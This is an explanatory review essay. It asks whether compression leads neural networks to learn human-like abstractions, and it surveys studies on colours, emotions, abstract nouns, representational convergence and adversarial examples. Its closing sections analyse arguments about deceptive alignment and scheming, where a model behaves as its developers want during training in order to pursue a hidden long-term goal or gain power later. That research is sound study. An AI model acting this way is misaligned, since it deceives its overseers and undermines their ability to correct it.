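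On 111 highly saturated, typical colours, the six language models agreed with human names 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 colours, they agreed with two computer models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time. People also agree most about typical colours, so part of this drop may come from less typical colours being harder to name. Still, agreement on typical colours overstated how closely the categories matched across the full set. These were small open models, so frontier models may do better.

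### How both results can hold

Most of the disagreement between the two ICLR papers comes from what they measured:

| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
| Things to categorise | Everyday nouns | Colours |
| Evidence from the model | Clusters of its embeddings | Words it chooses |
| What counts as an error | Spread of the embeddings within a category | Information lost about the colour a person sees |
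| What efficiency is relative to | The model's own clusters | The best possible code |

In rate-distortion theory, efficiency depends on how error is measured, so the same human categories can be efficient when error is based on human similarity judgments but inefficient when it is based on distances between a model's embeddings. For example, "bird" may summarize what people find similar well, even if a model's embeddings put penguins near fish.

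The categories found in a model's embeddings can also differ from those it uses in its answers. K-means gives most weight to the directions in which embeddings vary most, but Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature can control a network's answers while accounting for little of the variation. A model could therefore name things as people do even if the k-means clusters of its embeddings don't match human categories.

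Colours may also be an unusually easy case. They vary along a few continuous dimensions that most people perceive similarly, while what counts as furniture depends on use and convention.

Neither study varied compression pressure while keeping the training data fixed, so their results can show whether a model's categories are efficient or human-like, but not whether compression pressure produced them.

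### Does efficiency predict capability?

Shani and colleagues also disagree with Conklin and colleagues about whether efficient models are more capable. Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation (r = −0.20, p = 0.51) between the efficiency scores of 13 models and their results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Conklin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.52 between their measure of optimality and benchmark scores.

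Optimality is high when the information a model keeps helps to predict what comes next, which is closely related to what language models learn to do. Shani and colleagues' score improves when nouns form tight clusters, whether or not the clusters help the model do anything. The two measures are therefore unlikely to predict benchmark scores equally well.

The results may not conflict. Lower values of L mean greater efficiency, so a correlation of −0.20 means the more efficient models did slightly better. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39, which includes a relationship as strong as the one Conklin and colleagues found.

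L also seems to depend heavily on the model family. Gemma 2 9B had the least efficient score of the 13 models and the best exam result, while the original Gemma 2B was nearly as inefficient and had the worst exam result. This may be because D depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every number in them would multiply D by four and leave I(X;C) unchanged. Setting β to 1 can therefore give D a different weight in different models unless researchers first put the embeddings on a common scale.

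### Emotions

All of the evidence above comes from models well behind the current frontier. Shani and colleagues tested models with public weights, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is about two years old. Two newer comparisons include frontier models from 2026, though companies have released stronger ones since. Both comparisons cover concepts that are harder to define than birds or colours.

The current version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, judge 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. For each scenario, the person or model is told to imagine having been in the situation and having felt a named emotion, and then to rate the situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required. The ratings make each scenario a point in a 17-dimensional space, and each emotion a cloud of 18 points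 on average.

In every model, the ratings for each emotion formed tighter clusters that were further apart than in the human data. The contrast was strongest in the frontier models. A simple classifier used to identify the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.26 on the human ratings.

Some of this difference probably comes from how the study collected its human data. Each of the 72 participants, all in the United States, rated only 30 scenarios, and each scenario's human rating is an average over about four people, who often disagreed. This disagreement makes the emotions harder to tell apart. Each model rated every scenario itself. But *Too Categorical to be Human* reports that the main results survived checks for sampling noise. The differences between participants were also fairly consistent across the scenarios they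 rated, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them.

Naming the emotion in the prompt might have encouraged the models to give a stock answer. Without the name, the models' emotion categories became less distinct but were still more sharply separated than people's. The models also interpreted the scenario as a different emotion from the one intended 47% of the time. Among the scenarios they interpreted as intended, the separation was still greater than in people. Assigning the models different nationalities made almost no difference.

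This pattern resembles an information bottleneck whose relevance variable is the name of the emotion. The models' ratings keep what distinguishes guilt from shame and drop much of what distinguishes one case of guilt from another. But the study didn't measure bits or vary the pressure to compress. One simpler explanation is that a model learned from text what guilt is usually like and reports that whatever the details of the scenario.

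Versions of OLMo 3 saved during training suggest that the tight emotion clusters and the wide gaps between them appeared at different stages. After the first stage, on general web text, variation within each emotion was already below the human level, but so was the separation between emotions. The separation increased most in the next stage, on data with more reasoning. Later training to make the model a better assistant changed neither very much. A single pressure to compress may therefore not explain both the tight clusters and the wide gaps.

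### Abstract nouns

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied what people and models associate with abstract nouns such as "justice". They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instructions from an earlier experiment with people. The models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four types: sensation and movement, emotion and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words.

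The models gave far more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states far less. Chlapanis and colleagues then tested whether models and people used each type of answer for the same nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment with different nouns and types of answer gave 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better. When people re-sorted the answers of three frontier models by hand, the correlations hardly changed.

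The human figures come from comparing group averages, so one person's answers would match the group's less closely than 0.97 suggests. But the models' answers differed from the human average in a consistent way, which random variation between individuals wouldn't explain.

The models came much closer to people in another experiment, where they rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 dimensions, such as emotion, morality and colour. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two small Gemma models that tracked many of these dimensions. When they amplified these features in one of the models, it listed more properties of the matching type.

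The models therefore have much of the information needed to rate abstract nouns as people do, but don't use it in the same way when they answer freely. Whether a network seems to have learned a human-like abstraction can thus depend on the test. Explicit ratings would suggest that models and people have similar concepts of justice, while free answers would suggest that their concepts differ greatly. Since both tests used the same models, a difference in how much the models compress can't explain the different results.

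In the emotion study, the models resembled one another more than people did, and in the noun study they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Both results held across models from different companies, and the emotion study didn't find significantly closer agreement between models from the same family. This suggests that shared training data may explain more of the similarity than shared design does.

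## Comparisons between networks: do different learners reach the same abstractions?

If compression pressure alone determined which abstractions a network learns, separately trained networks should learn the same ones. Conklin and colleagues found that open language models cluster near one point close to their bound. That does not show that the models learned the same abstractions, because two codes can keep the same number of bits about different things, as the labels for danger and edibility did. Researchers therefore have to compare the distinctions that the networks draw. Three hypotheses predict, for different reasons, that these distinctions will often match.

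### Three hypotheses

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that different learners reach the same abstractions because of how the world is structured. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but anyone predicting what happens on the far side of the container needs only a few summaries, such as temperature. Under the hypothesis, many systems have low-dimensional summaries like this, and most minds will use them. Not every mind has to use every abstraction, since people on a tropical island may never need a concept of snow.

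*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks are biased toward simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks, which would leave fewer possible solutions.

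*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the weaker claim that learners should form similar abstractions if they have similar data and face similar pressures. It describes compression as one of the strongest of these pressures. The claim is based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, but squid, which also hunt in the sea, have no backbone and evolved a very different shape. Similarly, a change in architecture, training pressure or optimiser could lead learners to form different abstractions.

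To see how the hypotheses differ, imagine a network that senses the world by sonar and has an unfamiliar architecture. If objects are a natural abstraction, it should still learn about objects as long as it has to predict how they behave. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement if the network is large, does many tasks and gets much the same information from sonar as others get from cameras. The convergent hypothesis allows that it might agree with us about solid objects but not about finer categories. One reply to the essay objects that the pressures that matter, to predict well and use few resources, are nearly universal, which would make the natural and convergent hypotheses hard to tell apart. (The same reply guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction.)

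### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, Λ. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ).
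- Redundancy: either part alone reveals Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both zero, or at most some small ε.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two types of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice draws a coin and tosses it ten times in the morning (X₁) and ten more times in the afternoon (X₂). The morning's results help her predict the afternoon's, but only because both depend on the type of coin. Once she knows the type, the morning's results no longer improve her prediction, so the type mediates between X₁ and X₂. The type is also nearly redundant, because either set of ten tosses leaves, on average, about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about it.

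The theorem implies that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Bob might track the coin's type and year of minting, or just remember the list of the morning's results. He can work out the type from either, because his latent must account for everything the two batches have in common, and both batches reveal the type. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.006 bits here.

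Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use the morning's results or the afternoon's as his latent, so a concept that Alice can be sure of recovering from either one must be redundant.

Their numerical example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails, and knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

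The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than 1. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of tosses can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from each batch but leaves more of the shared information unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, which is reasonable if a rough value is enough, but they also note that some systems have no natural latent.

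Compression is relevant because a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect predictors with limited capacity to represent natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. They prove only that Bob's latent contains the natural latent's information. Bob may not use that information as a separate concept, and finding it inside a neural network could still be hard.

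The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same parts. The choice of parts helps determine which information a latent captures, as the relevance variable does in the information bottleneck. If X₁ and X₂ were tosses of two different coins from the same mint, a mediating latent would describe the mint instead of either coin.

### Do better models agree more?

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of items that the two lists share. It is 1 for identical lists and about 0.01 for unrelated ones.

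Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

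Their mathematical argument for convergence covers a family of contrastive learners, which learn to recognise whether two observations occurred close together. An ideal learner of this kind gives observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a,b) is the probability that they occur together. If gulls and the sea each appear in 1% of scenes and together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the logarithm is about 5.6 bits. Suppose that each scene corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same in both media, so a learner trained on pictures and another trained on text arrive at the same similarities.

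Huh and colleagues found that colours are arranged in roughly the same way in human perception, in language models' representations of colour words, and in a representation built from how often colours occur together in images. But this argument for convergence assumes that the text and image datasets have the same statistics, and it would apply equally to a learner with no preference for simplicity. It also fails when captions leave out information that is in the images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models.

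### Does the agreement survive better measures?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. First, scores on measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two representations, rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples, even when the representations are unrelated. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives them more chances of a high score.

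To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image many times, repeating the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the scores so that the new zero was the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. For example, if that score is 0.02, a raw score of 0.16 becomes (0.16 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.14.

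Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Because the distances between neighbours did not match across models, they propose that models converge only on which items are near each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure.

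*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Across the 204 pairs, the new measure had a correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score, and it too generally rose with model size.

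They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10% disagreement cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the local score kept 39% of its value and the global score 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both scores kept less than 6% and their increase with model size became much weaker, so agreement on distances was weak both locally and globally.

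The spanning tree is a less global measure than it sounds, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, which makes more than half of its links local. This may partly explain the high correlation between the two scores.

Models can disagree about distances while drawing the same distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a result that models trained on prediction tasks with a linear output layer learn representations determined up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch one direction a hundredfold without losing any information. Two models could therefore contain the same abstractions but represent them with very different prominence, much as Lampinen and colleagues found for easy and hard features.

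### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In a set of only 1,024 images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree just because the set contains no closer matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same queries but searched much larger collections for neighbours. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a photo of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photo's caption with one about the same make.

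| Items to search | Agreement on ten neighbours | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The larger collection can't explain the whole drop, because pairs of models trained on the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but few of the finer distinctions within them.

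The trend with capability also depends on how many neighbors are compared. With a million items to search, language models that predicted text better no longer agreed more with vision models on the ten nearest neighbors, but they still did on the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

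Short captions only partly explain why vision and language models disagree. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement between the two kinds of model stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, vision and language models agreed only 51% to 58% as well as good vision models agreed with each other. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures, they agreed 83% to 92% as well.

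This is strong evidence against a single shared representation, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence against natural abstractions, because that hypothesis doesn't require two learners to rank every pair of cars in the same order. It also doesn't show that the models compress in different ways. A car's pose changes many pixels but rarely affects the next word of a text, so the same compression pressure could lead a vision model to keep the pose and a language model to drop it.

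### Agreement that breaks under pressure

A nearest-neighbour test uses ordinary images, whereas an adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too little for people to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. For example, people still see an apple, but the network may confidently label it a toaster. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, conclude that human and machine classification agree in most cases, and that finding the exceptions takes active searching.

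Different networks often make the same mistakes. An adversarial example designed for one network tends to fool others, even if they have different architectures and learned from separate samples of images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to features that predict the label but are brittle, so tiny changes to the image reverse them. Since these features are in the data, different networks learn similar ones. If this is right, networks can converge on abstractions that people don't use, so agreement between networks doesn't show that their concepts are human-like.

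Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two closer by changing the classifier's design. Their network receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, inspired by how human eyes move. It also combines the predictions of several layers so that no single layer can dominate. They reported that it classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under a standard set of attacks, without training on adversarial examples.

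The changes needed to fool the network also made sense to people. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white as snow. The essay considers this one of the best examples of contingency, where networks learn human-like visual concepts only if their design makes them consistent across scales.

Later tests weaken this example considerably. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the official code and found that it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attacks. But the network's randomness and its way of combining layers had made damaging changes to the images hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues averaged over the randomness and designed their changes on a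 version that combined the layers more simply, accuracy on 100 test images fell to 11% and 14%, respectively.

Some of their changes were clearly meaningful to people, such as those that made a cat look like a dog, but others weren't. The multi-resolution design produced more meaningful changes, so it may bring a network's concepts somewhat closer to ours, but it didn't remove the disagreement. Part of the effect may come from the attack method, since Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that building a change out of several resolutions tends to make it look meaningful. They used this method to generate recognisable images from ordinary pretrained classifiers.

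### The same output from different internals

Networks can also give the same output for every input and still represent the inputs differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and connections.

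Kumar and colleagues took an evolved Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into a standard layered form. They then used SGD to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same picture. The two skulls looked identical. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the SGD-trained network, most units showed irregular patches, and the two sides apparently became symmetric only at the output.

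The contrast became clearer when Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They considered whether the trained network only looked this way because they had changed weights individually, but changing weights together in random directions gave the same contrast.

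This result is a problem for the view that ordinary training finds the shortest description of its data. A network that represents the symmetry once and reuses it should need fewer bits than one that draws each side separately, but SGD didn't find that solution, even though the architecture allowed it. The task did little to favor that solution, though, because the training data covered the whole picture and left no new cases on which a simpler rule would have done better.

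The evolved network may also have human-like parts because people chose which images to breed, and so favoured networks whose variations made sense to them. Kumar and colleagues studied three such pictures in depth and suggest that large language models could have similar faults. Their example is GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such signs become subtler or disappear in larger models.

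This internal difference affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained both kinds of network on one part of a picture, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again. The evolved networks kept the rest of the face intact for 30 rounds, while the conventionally trained ones gradually corrupted it. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more. They also lost their advantage when trained to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, a change that didn't fit how they represented the skull.

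Even tidy representations of the same data can differ. Lehman and Stanley give the example of y = |x|, seen only between −1 and 1. A network could represent it as two straight lines that continue forever or as one section of a repeating triangular wave. Both are simple and fit the data perfectly, but they give different values everywhere outside that range.

### Shared pressure, shared data or shared architecture

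When two networks agree, the cause could be a shared pressure to compress, shared data or a shared architecture. Most of these comparisons varied several of them at once:

| Comparison | Data | Architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models | Different media | Mostly transformers | Broad categories agree, but most fine distinctions don't |
| Language models with one another | Overlapping web text | Mostly transformers | Fine distinctions largely agree |
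| Image classifiers facing the same adversarial examples | Separate samples of similar images | Different | Often fooled by the same brittle features |
| Evolved and trained skull networks | Same picture | Same | Same output, different internals |
| Transformers learning modular addition | Same sums | Different attention | Same answers, often different algorithms |

Shared data probably explains much of the agreement. Image classifiers with different architectures learn similar brittle features, and models agree far more closely within a medium than across media. But the skull networks show that the same data and architecture can lead to different abstractions if the search method differs.

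Architecture also affects whether networks learn the same abstractions, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition showed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, but finds that architecture limits this convergence.

None of these comparisons varied compression pressure on its own. Larger language models usually have more capacity and train on more data, so the trend Huh and colleagues found could be due to simplicity bias or to either of their other two explanations. More pressure could even lead networks to learn less similar abstractions, since narrow models like those of Guo and colleagues may drop different features depending on their random starting weights.

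A more direct test would be to train many networks on the same data with the same architecture, varying only the weight decay or the initial weight size. If compression pressure determines which abstractions networks learn, networks from different random starts should agree more as the pressure rises, at least until it forces them to drop useful features. Repeating the test with different data would show how much of that agreement depends on the data. Researchers would also have to include adversarial images and compare the networks with people, because otherwise they could mistake a brittle feature the networks share for a human concept.

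## Arguments from simplicity about the goals a network will learn

A network can have a human concept without acting on it. A con artist understands honesty about as well as an honest person does, and uses that understanding to lie more convincingly. Even if compression gave networks exactly the concepts people have, we wouldn't know which ones would guide a network's behaviour. Some AI alignment researchers argue that simplicity makes good goals easy to learn, while others argue that it makes deceptive goals even easier to learn.

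### Pointing at a concept the network already has

The hopeful argument comes from *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020). Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so it would contain their values, but nobody could easily pick those values out and use them as a goal. Real networks have far too little capacity to predict people this way and must use summaries instead. Many networks, for example, represent "tree" with a single unit or direction. Wentworth expects the same of human values, because a good summary of a person includes what that person values. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values.

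If a network has already learned a concept of good behaviour, training on human feedback only has to connect the network's actions to that concept, rather than define good behaviour from scratch. Suppose that human values take 100,000 bits to write out in full, but the network already has them as one of about a million concepts. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, 20 bits are enough to pick out the right one. A review posted below Wentworth's essay makes a similar point in terms of learning theory. The simpler the labels are relative to what the network has already learned from unlabelled data, the fewer labels it needs, although it always needs some.

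Wentworth still thought this would probably fail. Even if the network has a simple representation of human values, he gave only a 10–20% chance that training would lead the network to adopt it as its goal. That put the overall chance of success at about 10% in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term. He was mainly worried that developers would select for the appearance of good behavior by trying various training objectives and keeping the systems that seemed to behave well.

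In later comments, he distinguished human values from the things people care about. He was confident that trees, cars and other people are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. A network could therefore have compact concepts of people, pain and promises but no compact concept of how to weigh a broken promise against someone's pain.

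Another commenter on the essay distinguishes two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. The commenter doubts that this is a natural abstraction, and wouldn't recognise it even from ten examples. The second is whatever people refer to when they use the phrase. Any model that learns from human language will pick up this concept, whether or not it is natural, but the concept is full of contradictions. The commenter expects an AI pursuing it to produce a lot of performative virtue and do little to improve the world. So the version of human values that is easiest to point to may not be one we would want a powerful system to pursue.

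### Complex values and mixed ones

Wentworth assumes that his readers know the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that human values are complex and that leaving out part of them could be disastrous. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine gets her out by blowing up the building. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution gave people many separate drives because each happened to help their ancestors reproduce, so no short formula generates them all.

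Wentworth replies that trees are also complicated and messy inside, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. A concept that takes many bits to store can take very few to point to. This seems right, but the problem in Yudkowsky's example remains. An excellent model of people would include the fact that the wisher wanted their mother to survive. A machine with that model would still blow up the building if the wish specified her distance from the fire instead of what the wisher wanted.

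Another objection is that a trained system's goals may not correspond to any single concept. Humans evolved in a world full of natural abstractions, such as stars, predators and offspring, but came to value a mixture of many things, and the details depended on accidents of our history. Training might likewise leave an AI valuing a mixture of human well-being and by-products of training. The usual reply is that developers control an AI's data much more closely than evolution controlled ours. Individual people also learn many of their values ready-made from their culture.

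A simplicity bias by itself would make goals that mix many concepts less likely, because a goal that combines ten concepts needs ten pointers and some way to weigh them. Such goals are more likely if early training produces many rules of thumb that later training never reorganizes. The networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with SGD to reproduce an image of a skull suggest this can happen, since they never reached the better-organized solution that their architecture allowed.

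The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares support their central thesis with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. As the essay describes it, the thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals unlike the quantity it selects for, but not how often this happens when the system has already learned detailed concepts of what its designers want.

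### Why simplicity might favour deceptive goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) assumes that networks will have those concepts. He imagines training so varied and difficult that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can do well. At least three kinds of model could then behave perfectly throughout training. Hubinger compares them to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell.

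| Kind of model | What its goal has to specify | Cost if the developers' aim becomes more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned (Jesus) | Everything the developers want | Rises |
| Corrigibly aligned (Luther) | Where to find out what they want | Rises |
| Deceptively aligned (Pascal) | Any outcome in the long term | Stays about the same |

Hubinger divides each model into a model of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. All three kinds of model need about the same world model and planning procedure, so any difference in their description lengths comes from the goal. The deceptive model's goal could be as simple as having as many gold coins as possible in the long run. Its weights don't have to specify the developers' aim as a goal, because it can work out what to do each time it runs. If it misbehaved now, training would change it, so it can get more coins by behaving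 as the developers want until it is safe to stop. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model has the shortest description if the developers' aim is complex enough.

He accepted that deceptive models are slower, because deceptive reasoning takes extra computation. He guessed that a model trained only to predict text wouldn't be deceptive, since prediction is a simple enough goal to learn directly. He was more worried about later training on complex goals such as human approval.

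Comparing description lengths matters only if training tends to find the simplest solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view and cited grokking as evidence for it. The skull networks are evidence against it, because their internal structure depended on how people had searched for them. But Hubinger thought deception was likely even if the route matters. A half-trained model has rough goals, such as getting the coins in front of it. Extending such a goal into the indefinite future is a small change, and he argued it would immediately improve the model's behaviour in training by giving it a reason to do whatever the developers want.

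### How many bits a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith examined these arguments in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A scheming model performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model would scheme if it were somewhat better than humans, understood its own situation and came from fairly standard training on long, realistic tasks. The claim that schemers have simpler goals contributed little to this estimate.

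Carlsmith's section on that claim, *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, separates several meanings of "simple". Hubinger means the length of a program that does what the network does. That length depends on the programming language, and the effect of changing languages could easily outweigh the difference between two goals. Carlsmith prefers to count the weights a network uses, because training has a limited number to allocate. In a third usage, a model is simple just because training is likely to produce it, which makes "training favours simple models" true by definition.

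Next, Carlsmith estimates how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights on average. Even if a schemer didn't need the concept of honesty, leaving it out would save only about a millionth of the model's capacity.

The real saving should be far smaller, because a schemer has to know what its developers mean by honesty in order to appear honest. The comparison should therefore count only the extra weights needed to pursue honesty rather than something else, once the model understands both. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs a more complex mind to pursue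 it than to pursue pleasure.

Some concepts might still be easier to turn into goals than others, and a schemer can use whichever is easiest. Carlsmith suggests a rough limit on this advantage. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, each could have a 50-bit label. At one weight per bit, pointing to an average concept would take at most 50 more weights than pointing to the easiest one, or one part in 20 billion of the model's capacity.

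But whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects a model. Mingard and colleagues found that training small networks was much like drawing random weights until some fit the data. If that holds for large models, and each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, then a difference of 50 bits makes the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely as the other. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, but the example shows that a goal can use a negligible share of a network's capacity and still be much less likely than a simpler one.

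Carlsmith also doubts the argument because it could predict goals unrelated to training. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough simplicity bias should produce hydrogen maximisers, even if the training was only about gold coins. Most people who worry about scheming expect goals more closely connected to training. They could reply that concepts which come up often in training are easier to turn into goals. But the developers' intended goal comes up often too, so this would also make good goals easier to learn.

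A network that favors simple patterns may not also favor simple goals. A simplicity bias is useful for predicting the world partly because simple explanations are often true. Carlsmith points out that this reason doesn't carry over to goals, which aren't true or false in the same way. A network might still favor simple goals if the same machinery produces both its predictions and its goals.

Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the benefit is small and the disadvantage of their extra reasoning substantially outweighs it. Developers might be able to increase that disadvantage, for example by giving models less time or making them reason in writing that people can read.

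### Counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Very many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while relatively few goals would make it behave well for good reasons. On this argument, we should therefore expect a model to scheme unless something in training favours the good goals.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and one experiment trained a network to add such pairs using only 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples get most other sums wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should have failed on new sums, but it generalised. Belrose and Pope also cite a study that deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data. These bad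 solutions were usually close to the good ones, yet ordinary training avoided them.

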